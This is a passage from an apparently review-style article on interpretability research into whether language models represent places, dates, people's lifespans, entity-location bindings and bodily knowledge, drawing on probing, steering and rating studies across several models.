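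These failures are evidence against a ready-made map in degrees or timeline in years, but they don't rule out one with a different shape. Karkada and colleagues showed that the vectors for years lie along a curve, and a linear readout fitted to one part of a curve can be badly wrong on the next part. Llama-2-7B also did slightly better on the missing periods than static word vectors, which scored below zero.

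### What spelling gives away

Names often reveal where and when they come from. "Iowa's Dallas County" includes its state, and the form of "Blanche of Castile" suggests medieval royalty. To measure how much of the published scores such clues could explain, Garg trained predictors on runs of two to four letters from each name. Their scores are the floors in the table below, and the other columns show how much of the possible improvement over those floors the Llama-2 probes achieved.

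| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

At the scale of the world and the United States, the probes clearly pass the floor test. Spelling explains half to two-thirds of the raw scores, but the activations explain most of what is left.

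On New York City, however, neither model clearly beats the floor. The smaller model's score of 0.22 is below it, and the larger model's 0.36 is within its margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did relatively well on the city and suggested that bigger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models may instead be better at using the borough names and numbers in the strings. The earlier tests are consistent with this explanation, because leaving out a whole borough raised the 70B model's error to 0.433, close to the error from guessing.

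For the years when people died, spelling alone scores 0.60. The published scores of 0.785 and 0.835 beat that baseline, but they cover much less of the gap between it and a perfect score than the US place scores do, even though the raw scores are close. The 7B model, at 0.785, covers less than half of the gap.

The floor for songs, films and books is low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works in either the training data or the test data. A predictor therefore could not learn from the spelling of one Stephen King title and apply it to another.

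### The right century

Barenholtz asked what the extra accuracy consists of. For historical figures, 99.6 percent of the variation in year of death is between centuries. A predictor given only each person's century would therefore score an R² of almost 1, so R² barely measures accuracy within a century.

The probe on Llama-2-7B was poor at distinguishing years within the same century. The correlation between predicted and true years was 0.12, so the probe would generally do little better than chance at telling which of two people from the same century died first, such as Newton in 1727 and Mozart in 1791. Half of its predictions were off by more than 95 years. A model may still be able to state Mozart's year of death when asked, but the exact year would have to come from somewhere else in the network, because the linear direction at the end of the name is too coarse to supply it.

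Another comparison shows that predicting roughly when a person lived takes little computation. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it shares links with. A probe on these vectors predicted year of death with an R² of 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people. The comparison favours the fixed vectors in one respect, because each vector already belongs to an identified person, whereas the model has to work out from the name who is meant. But once the person is identified, the words that surround them in text are enough to predict their year of death about as well as the model's activations do.

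The evidence for a map is stronger for places than for death years. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.90 and the fixed vectors 0.79, with typical errors of 758 and 2,448 kilometres respectively. Much of this advantage came from choosing the right country, and within countries the probe ordered places only weakly (a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries better, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, so Llama-2 encodes some geography finer than country labels. For death years, the same procedure gave a correlation of only 0.13 within centuries.

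Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that fine positions should be hard to read. In their account, word vectors encode position as a sum of waves. The strongest waves are the longest, so they separate distant places or dates, while weaker and shorter ones add detail. For an idealised, evenly spaced set of words, they proved a bound on the squared error of a probe that reads the r strongest components:

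squared error ∝ r^(−1/D)

D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map, so halving the bound takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits what Gurnee and Tegmark saw when they limited their probes to the strongest components. A few components were enough to recover the rough order of places and dates, but accurate values took many more.

### Changing the representation

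Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some that individually tracked location or date, and called them space neurons and time neurons. These neurons developed during ordinary training, without anyone supplying coordinates or dates as labels.

In Llama-2-7B, the activity of one time neuron had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activity at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They compared the neuron with nine others in the same layer. They took neurons like this one as very strong evidence that the model uses what it has learned about space and time.

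A second experiment suggests that "time" and "space" may be too broad as names for these neurons. The researchers set single neurons to zero and checked which predictions in Wikipedia articles got worse by the largest amount. For one space neuron, the ten most affected predictions were all about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For a time neuron, they were mostly the opening words of album titles, in passages about music from the early 1990s. The space neuron could encode latitude, which the model uses to predict climate, or the theme of tropical weather. None of the interventions changed a person's dates, so they don't show that the model uses the death-year direction.

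Work on cities comes closer to such a test. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses how Chen and colleagues trained probes for latitude and longitude, then pushed a city's activation towards or away from the position that matched its true coordinates. Pushing it away made the model markedly worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". The paper objects that Chen and colleagues should not have measured success against the true answers, and that they altered only the match with real-world geography. The worse performance is also ambiguous, since disturbing an activation can spoil an answer in many ways. If moving Tokyo's activation to the position for Bangkok's coordinates made the model answer "Thailand", that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a map.

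### Newer models

Later work has extended parts of these results to models other than Llama-2, which dates from 2023. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) probed models after tuning them to predict locations from descriptions. In most settings the probes' error kept falling until near the final layer, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's scores levelled off halfway through the model. Because the tuning rewarded accurate locations, it may have improved how the models represent location, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model learns from text alone.

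Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied commercial models from companies including OpenAI and Google that turn a text into a single vector. These companies do not give access to the activations, so the researchers used only the output. They subtracted the vectors of early texts from those of late ones to obtain a time axis, then ranked other texts by their position along it:

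time axis = sum of (late text − early text)

The axis put the texts in a meaningful chronological order, and the same approach recovered some geography. The texts included State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025. Such texts discuss the events of their day, so a model could put them in chronological order using their topics, without representing dates.

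Barenholtz reproduced the death-year result, but on Llama-2-7B and the older Pythia. The newer studies examine places and documents, so they don't show whether current models place people in time more precisely.

### Objects in a described room

People are often in places that maps don't name, such as at the foot of the stairs or behind a door, so a model has to work out their positions from the text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.2 3B with sentences built from 61 household objects and six relations, such as "The cup is above the table".

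Linear probes identified the relation with almost perfect accuracy in all three layers tested. Accuracy has no room to improve because the sentence itself contains the word "above".

The geometry is harder to explain away. The directions for opposite relations, such as left and right, were opposite, and the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" was close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "to the right". The activations for the second object in a sentence roughly mirrored those for the first. In "the cup is above the table", for example, the activations for "table" resemble those for "below", although that word never appears. But this structure was clean only after the researchers reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best separate the relations. The cosine similarity between the summed and actual directions for such diagonals (1 means identical, 0 means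 unrelated) was 0.99 in those dimensions but about 0.40 in the full activations.

In the causal test, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the directions to the activation at the end of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3 percent of 600 trials. It matched in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 62 percent for "in front" and 5 percent for "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that would not explain why steering usually failed for "behind", which is a single word. Since the model had to name the relation, the steering may also have made words like "above" more likely without changing where the model represented the object. A stricter test would be to ask the model about a consequence of the object's position, such as which object gets wet when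 a glass tips over.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that layouts of this kind are patchy. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of spatial problem. Probes for the relevant positions peaked at an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40. Patching activations in the middle layers shifted the answers towards the altered layout, so the model used the information. But the features for one kind of problem overlapped little with those for another.

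*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested whether models combine stated relations into a map, as psychologists have proposed animals do. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relations, even between invented names. They mostly stored each relation as a link between two things and combined the links when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one shared coordinate system as they read. Changing the stored links gave the models "false memories" that altered their answers in predictable ways, so the links pass the use test.

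### What year is it now?

Working out someone's age from their date of birth requires the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year a model treats as the current one, first by asking it and then by checking which verb tenses it predicts. A model should predict "was" after "In 1960 there", and "will" after the same phrase with a future year. The tense test takes the current year to be the first one for which present and future forms together are more likely than past forms.

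In 13 models trained only to predict text, the grammatical year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The stated year was far less stable at this stage. When asked the question in ten different wordings, OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After further training to follow instructions, all its answers were 2023, in line with its training data.

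The two measures now agreed but depended on different processes. In the larger OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction at the last token of the year that controlled the tense. When they replaced its value with one from another year's prompt, the verb changed tense to match the new year. The parts of the network that mattered for the direct question varied with the wording.

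When researchers tried to change the date, the year the model stated differed from the year its verbs implied. They tuned OLMo2-1B to take the current year from its instructions, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the right year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. Told that it was 2058, the model answered 2058 but used verbs that implied 2030. Similarly, after training on text with every date moved forward by 200 years, the model stated 2223 but used verbs that implied 2022. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied year, but not both together.

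More recent models have the same problem. With the date in its instructions, Qwen3.5-9B always stated the right year but had the right grammatical year for only 1 percent of the dates. Qwen3.5-27B did best on grammar, at 53 percent.

The current year implied by a model's verb tenses closely follows the statistics of its training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs after phrases like "In 2015 there" in the last stage of OLMo2's training data. The counts implied that the current year was 2024, and the two OLMo2 models' own verbs implied 2023 and 2024. A model could therefore correctly calculate that someone born in 1950 turns 108 in 2058, and in the next sentence write about 2040 as if it were still to come.

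### Where a person is now

A model can store the Caspian Sea's coordinates along with its name because they are the same in every text that mentions it. People move, so a person's name isn't enough to determine where they are. Gurnee and Tegmark's maps contain no people, and the only date they predicted for each person is the year that person died. Passages like the one about Alice and Bob do link people to places, but only to places stated in the text.

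Suppose Ann's flight from Lima to Madrid took off three hours ago. A stored map gives the locations of the two cities, and binding can link both to Ann, but she is in neither. To locate her, a model has to combine the route with the time that has passed.

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tested eight open chat models on 320,000 prompts covering 289 cities and 37 time zones. Most did well on questions that involved only time, but poorly when they had to connect time with geography. Overall scores improved with model size, so the largest current models may do better. The study examined the models' answers, not their activations, and asked about cities, which, unlike people, do not move.

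This distinction matters in practice. If someone in Toronto writes that their father has just collapsed at home in Leeds, the ambulance has to go to Leeds, and they need to call a British number. A probe could read both cities' coordinates perfectly from the model's activations even if the model gave the emergency number for Toronto.

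## Do models tie a particular person to a place and a lifespan?

A model can get facts about a person from its training text or from the prompt. It learns during training that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902 and died in 1994, and stores those facts in its weights. But when a prompt introduces people the model has no record of, as in "Marta lives in Turin. Owen lives in Cork," the model has to link each person to their city as it reads.

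### How facts collect at a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, and they found three steps. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject, here Beats Music, to the activation at the last token of the subject's name. Information about the requested relation, here ownership, then moves from the rest of the sentence to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers use that relation to extract the answer from the name's activation.

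Geva and colleagues examined what a name's activation contained by running it through the model's output step, which turns an activation into a ranking of possible next tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share came close to 50 percent in later layers. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave only 4 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, so most of these associations come from the layers rather than the token embeddings.

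The models also used this activation. When the researchers blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name in a few neighbouring middle or upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. Still, many of the words that appear at a name are loose associations, such as "career" and "retired", which would fit thousands of athletes besides Montana.

The last step, reading the answer out, is often simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took relations such as "plays the instrument" and approximated everything the model does between the name and the answer with one formula:

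answer activation ≈ W × (name activation) + b

Each relation has its own W, a grid of weights, and b, a list of numbers. Hernandez and colleagues worked these out from eight examples by measuring how small changes in a name's activation changed the model's output, then applied the formula to other names. They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48 percent of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. They also used the formula in reverse to calculate the change to Miles Davis's activation that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". After they made that change, the model wrote that he played the guitar.

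Formulas of this kind worked poorly for some other relations. None matched more than 6 percent of GPT-J's answers about who runs a company, although the model named many chief executives correctly. They did worst on relations whose answers are the names of people or companies, so a link from one person to another may take a more complicated form than a link from a person to an instrument.

The relations about people included their parents, occupation, native language and university, and the birth years of 19 presidents. Only one linked people directly to a place, by matching a given name to a likely birthplace. Hernandez and colleagues classed it as implicit bias, along with guesses about a person's religion. A correct answer shows that a model has learned where a name is common, but not that it knows where anyone lives.

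A fact can also be decoded from a model's internal state at the name even when the model answers incorrectly. The researchers stated a falsehood to GPT-J twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. Its top answer was true for 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts, while the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer for 54 percent.

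### Changing a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied how the activation for a person's name encodes their birth year. They asked Llama 2 13B when each of 1,000 well-known people was born and recorded the years it gave. They also recorded the activation at the last token of each name, about a third of the way through the network. Then they used partial least squares to look for directions along which the activations rise and fall with the stated years.

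Seven directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions predicted the years the model gave with an R² of 0.91. When the researchers shuffled the years or used random activations, the method found nothing. These controls rule out chance fits, but the result could still reflect clues in the spelling of the names. The score also measures only how well a name's activation predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

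Heinzerling and Inui then added varying amounts of one direction to the activations around a name, in five neighbouring layers, and repeated the question. Without an edit, the model correctly gave 1902 as Popper's birth year. Strengthening the edit along one direction raised the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964 and 1968, and reversing it lowered the answer to 1882 and 1880. Another direction worked less well. It moved the answer steadily later, but reversing it gave 1619 and then 1888.

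Across 100 people whom the researchers had not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated birth year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the year always rose as the edit got stronger. The direction passes the use test for the question "When was this person born?"

A birth year also constrains other facts about a person's life. If Popper had been born in 1957, he would have died at about 37, and his first major book would have come out 23 years before his birth. At the strongest settings, the model gave his birth year as 2012, 18 years after his death. If the direction encoded the start of a lifespan, editing it should also change the model's answers about facts that depend on the birth year.

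Heinzerling and Inui edited a model's representations of people along the birth-year direction and asked the model when those people had died. The stated death year moved with the edit, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But edits aimed at one property generally moved others too, even when the two were unrelated, such as a town's population and its longitude. These side effects had an average correlation of 0.58, so the death year moved only a little more reliably than facts with no special connection to the edit. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property being edited and 0.53 for side effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that models have general directions for small and large numbers, and that the larger model also has more specific ones.

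Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. If an edit moved Popper's birth 55 years later and his death five years later, the correlation could still be perfect, although his life would have shrunk from 92 years to 42. A direction that encodes how recently someone lived would produce the same pattern, by making every date connected with Popper somewhat later.

The researchers left open whether a person's position along the direction determines how a model answers comparisons, such as whether Einstein or Popper was born first. A stronger test would be to shift Popper's position to match a birth in 1957, then ask the model how old he was in 1970, when he died and who could have taught him. If the direction encodes his lifespan, the model should give his age as 13, move his death by about as many years as his birth, and name teachers from a later generation. Its answer for the population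 of Vienna, where he was born, should stay the same.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year experiments covered only famous people. They drew their subjects from the most prominent tenth of entries in the database Wikidata, which has no entry for most people, and judged prominence by the number of links in Wikidata and the length of Wikipedia articles.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used dictionary learning to find out how a model distinguishes names it can recall facts about from names it cannot. They tested two sizes of Gemma 2, and later Llama 3.1 8B, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

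At the last token of a name, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features separated known from unknown names in all four categories, and those that did so best were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, and on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of "Michael Jordan".

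Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-name feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to the attention heads that extract facts from a name, which attend to the name less when the unknown-name feature is strong. The edits were large, though, at around twice the usual size of the activations.

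In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for unfamiliar names are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can produce a wrong answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When researchers suppressed the features for familiar names, the model declined to answer.

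Anthropic describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet for very famous people, such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin. The company reports that features of this kind respond to pictures of the person and to names and descriptions in many languages. Whether a model has such a feature for someone depends on how much material about that person it saw in training.

If Marta is a retired bus driver who has never appeared in print, her full name would probably activate the same features as Wilson Brown's. This is an inference from how Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names, since the only people they tested were basketball players. If it is correct, the features track whether someone left a written record rather than whether they exist or are alive. A model is right to decline to answer when asked where Marta was born. But if the same features also influenced how seriously it took a danger to her, people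 with little written about them would be worse off for a reason unrelated to the danger. The experiments covered only factual questions, so they don't show whether this happens.

Shared names create the opposite problem. A plumber called Michael Jordan has a familiar name, but the facts that collect at its last token are about the basketball player. A model needs other information from the prompt to tell the two men apart.

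### Marta in Turin, Owen in Cork

The model's only information about Marta and Owen comes from the prompt. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues turn such a prompt into statements like LivesIn(Marta, Turin). They do this by pairing each place with the name whose activation carries the best-matching binding tag. The study used countries, but the method would be the same for cities.

The score for each match uses 50 directions out of the model's 5,120 dimensions:

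score = w₁a₁b₁ + w₂a₂b₂ + … + w₅₀a₅₀b₅₀

For each direction, a is the position of the name's activation along it, b is the position of the place's activation, and w is the direction's weight. The score is high when the two activations lie on the same side along the directions with the largest weights.

Feng and colleagues looked for the directions by first erasing the tags. They moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of changes, one to a name and one to a place, that together restored the right answers. Choosing directions by their effect on the answers ties them to what the model uses. Swapping two people's positions along these directions made the model swap their countries, whereas random sets of directions could not do this without also swapping the content.

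The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage contained three facts about each of two people. In the table, overlap is the number of statements in both the probes' list and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Passage | Model's answers: all six facts right | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
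| Template sentences | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Rewritten as a story | 93% | 55% | 90% |
| Story translated into Spanish | 40% | 26% | 78% |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% | 99% |

When the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap fell to about a third, roughly what choosing between the two people at random would give. The binding therefore accounts for much of the score. Some of the errors in the stories occur before any pairing, when the probes misidentify the countries or foods. The country probe found the right pair in 92 percent of stories, and the food probe did so in 85 percent.

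Philosophers also study *propositional interpretability*, which means reading statements off a model's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing is far from an open-ended method that could find statements nobody anticipated. It says Feng and colleagues partly address this, because their method combines names and countries that it has learned separately. The method still has a fixed vocabulary, with 14 to 60 entries per category, and covers only three relations.

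The method also becomes unreliable when the passage includes a third person. If the passage added that Kofi lives in Accra, the matching scores might not clearly separate him from Owen, although swapping tags between the second and third people still worked. The 50 directions partly track the order in which a text mentions things, so they may contain information unrelated to binding.

### Longer lists and changing facts

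Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain how models link people to places when the order of mention is no longer reliable. To answer "Where does Owen live?", a model can find the city whose activation contains information about Owen. This method doesn't work for "Who lives in Cork?", because attention carries information only forwards through the text. "Cork" comes after "Owen", so the activation at "Owen" contains nothing about Cork. The model instead follows a pointer that leads directly to the name.

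A simulation that combined order of mention with these two methods reached 95 percent agreement with the models' next-token predictions. In the middle of a long list, the signal from order spreads over neighbouring entries, so it could favour the city of someone mentioned just before or after Owen.

People have more than one property, so a model also has to keep Owen's city separate from his job. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that two directions in the activations form a grid, with one cell for each pairing of an entity and a relation. The researchers patched activations to 10,000 points across the grid, and the model's answer matched the cell each point fell in. In the running example, moving from the cell for Marta's city to the cell for Owen's would change "Turin" to "Cork", and moving to the cell for Marta's job would produce her job.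 The grid is close to a small record for each person, and it passes both the use test and the binding test.

Such a record must also change when the facts do, for example when Marta moves from Turin to Cork and Owen takes over her flat. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested a comparable problem, using texts in which objects move among seven boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes from the activation at the end of the text. If models track people the way they track the contents of boxes, a model may compute where Marta is only when asked, without maintaining an up-to-date list of where everybody is. Qin and colleagues' finding that models store spatial relations as separate links also supports this. The model's answers could still be accurate, but its activations need not represent that Marta is now in Cork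 until a question makes it relevant.

Some links between people depend on who did what. "Marta treated Owen" and "Owen treated Marta" contain the same words but have different patients. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses sentences like these to separate computation, the process that assigns the roles, from readout, the answer a model gives when asked who did the treating. A patching experiment can confuse the two, because a direction may control the readout without playing any part in the computation. Likewise, a patch that swaps Marta's and Owen's cities shows what the answer depends on, but not how the model linked each person to a city while reading.

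### Whole lives as sequences

A life is a long sequence of events that can only happen in certain orders, rather than a single fact like a city or a birth year. Two projects trained transformers on records of such sequences.

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish national registers, which cover about six million people. They turned each person's records from 2008 to 2015 into a chronological sequence. The tokens were codes for diagnoses, jobs, income levels, places of residence and so on, with no ordinary prose, and each event also carried the person's age and the date.

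Some of what the model learned resembles the number lines found in language models. The income codes began as 100 arbitrary symbols, and training arranged them from lowest to highest. Similarly, the birth year 1963 ended up closest to 1962 and 1964.

The model also compressed each person's sequence into a single vector and used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the four years after the start of 2016. Savcisens and colleagues measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, corrected for people whose fate was unknown, such as emigrants. The coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. life2vec scored 0.41, 11 percent better than the next best method. The vector summarizes one person's life, but its content depends on the task, because the model learns to keep whatever helps it make that prediction.

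In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, on the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German household survey. They wrote each event, such as finishing an apprenticeship or receiving a diagnosis, as a short structured record in words, with the person's age and the year. Given the start of a history, the model had to predict the next event and the age at which it happened.

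| Model | Right event | Right event and age | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

LifeSentence outperformed decision trees mainly in predicting when events happen. The two methods predicted the next event almost equally well, but when LifeSentence predicted the right event, it also predicted the exact age 57 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the trees. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's performance partly to what it had already learned from text about the meanings of jobs, qualifications and illnesses. Its lead over the small transformer is consistent with that explanation, but a model with 24 billion parameters may also be better at learning from the survey.

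The tuned model learned constraints on the order of life events. Given shuffled histories with the dates removed, it put pairs of events in the right order more than 90 percent of the time. When a history contained one event inserted from another source, it identified that event 93.9 percent of the time. It predicted death as the next event with 29.8 percent accuracy, compared with 10.3 percent for decision trees, and when it missed a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead. Liu and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model learned how illness leads to death, and not only how common each event is. However, a model would produce the same results if it had learned only which records tend to follow others, and had no representation of what an illness does to a person.

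Both projects show that a transformer can learn regular patterns in human lives from sequences of events. They provide much less evidence about ordinary chat models, because life2vec is a separate network trained on register codes, and LifeSentence was tested after training on thousands of life histories designed for the purpose. An untuned model might have learned some of the same patterns from biographies and obituaries, although those favour people with unusual lives. The scores in the table do not show how much the model had learned before the extra training. They also measure predictions, so they don't show whether the activations contain anything like a timeline for a particular person.

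LifeSentence histories avoid the difficulties that Marta and Owen present because every event belongs to one person and comes with an age and a year. In a chat, a user might write, "My mother broke her hip the winter my son was born, and she has lived with me in Turin ever since." To place these events correctly, a model has to separate three lives, date the events relative to one another and infer that the mother moved in with the user.

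## How much do models know about having a human body?

A model could link a person to a place and a lifespan without representing that they have a body, since companies also have addresses, founding dates and sometimes closing dates. Human bodies get hungry and tired, have knees that bend only one way, and can reach some shelves but not others. People learn much of this by having a body, but a language model has to learn it from writing, and people seldom write down what every reader already knows.

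### Words rated by sense and body part

Psychologists measure bodily knowledge by asking people to rate words. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words from 0 to 5 for how much they experience what the word names through each of sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sensing of internal states such as hunger). They also rated how much they experience it by acting with each of the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the torso, the mouth and throat, and the rest of the head. The average ratings give each word a profile of 11 numbers. "Shouter", for example, scores high for hearing and for the mouth and throat.

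Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 of these words. The models also rated words for seven qualities that don't refer directly to the senses or to movement, such as how pleasant, large or easy to imagine something is. GPT-4's ratings of these qualities had a median rank correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings, compared with 0.57 for the senses and body parts. GPT-3.5's correlations were 0.64 and 0.35.

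The published version, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, added Google's PaLM and Gemini. People disagree with one another about such ratings, so the researchers also set a fairer standard by checking whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as a second person did. The table shows how often they found no shortfall.

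| Kind of rating | Number of ratings | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities such as pleasantness and size | 7 | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Body parts used to act | 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 met the standard for any sense or body part. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why body parts came last, though the ratings can't distinguish between them. People may write less about movement than about what they see or hear, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

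The researchers first asked the models how much they experienced each word through the senses, and the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience it, so the scores measure what a model has learned about people in general. The scores come from the model's answers, not its activations.

### Do pictures help?

GPT-4, which trained on images as well as text, gave ratings for sight that correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.27 for the text-only GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most on the ratings that correlate with sight ratings among people. This relationship explained 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over the text-only PaLM. But the models in each pair may also differ in size and in much of their training, so training on images may not have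 caused the gains.

Image training shows little benefit when the models compared are more closely matched. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared four text models with image-trained models built on top of them. On 1,400 questions about colours, shapes, bodies, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, the image-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. Yang and colleagues point out that captions mostly describe what is visible in a picture. A photograph of someone lifting a suitcase, for example, doesn't show how heavy the suitcase feels.

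Training on human ratings is far more effective. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) measured whether words with similar profiles in the human ratings also had similar profiles in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The correlation was 0.19 before training and 0.72 after the researchers trained the model on people's ratings of English words. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.58.

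The model got no new senses from this training, so part of the original shortfall may have come from difficulty in turning what it knew into numbers on a scale. Or it may have learned new facts about bodies from the ratings. Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also raised the score for body parts from 0.11 to 0.35. This gives the first explanation limited support, because people often handle the things they touch, and a model could carry over that pattern without knowing more about movement. Training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely improved the ratings.

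### Reading body parts from word vectors

In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) came closer to probing for body parts. They trained predictors to estimate all 11 Lancaster ratings for about 34,000 words and phrases from their vectors. Two of the three sets of vectors were static, and the third came from BERT, an early transformer. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.028. The best predictor's error was 0.016 with the BERT vectors and 0.015 with the static Word2Vec vectors.

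This is clearly better than guessing, but BERT's layers did no better than Word2Vec, which learns from neighbouring words. The comparison puts BERT at a disadvantage because it is designed to use context, and Gupta and colleagues gave it each word without a sentence. A sentence such as "she kicked the door open" gives a model more information than the word "kick" alone.

A word's spelling alone gives some information about which sense or body part it relates to. The researchers used the BERT predictor to find nonsense words that it rated highly for a sense or body part, such as "caeduseousness" for internal sensation, then asked 281 students to match the words to senses or body parts. The students' choices agreed well with the predictions for internal sensation (a correlation of 0.73) and moderately for the torso (0.57), but not significantly for the feet and legs, the mouth or the rest of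 the head. For internal sensation, the students' choices and the predictor's ratings both favoured certain letter sequences, and students often chose words containing "tion". A probe for bodily sensation could therefore be detecting the endings of abstract nouns.

Yang and colleagues took several models' last-layer activations for words about the senses, including words for hunger and fullness, and checked whether each word was closer to a synonym than to an opposite. The synonym was closer 72 percent of the time in BERT and 68 percent in Word2Vec, while GPT-2 was at chance. Several models placed "sugarless" nearer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", which suggests that they relied on the form of the word.

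The test is also a poor way to find a representation of hunger. "Hungry" and "full" both describe the stomach, so their activations should be similar in many respects even if one direction separates them cleanly. A probe trained to tell the two apart could detect that direction even if comparing their overall similarity would miss it.

### Knowing and bringing to mind

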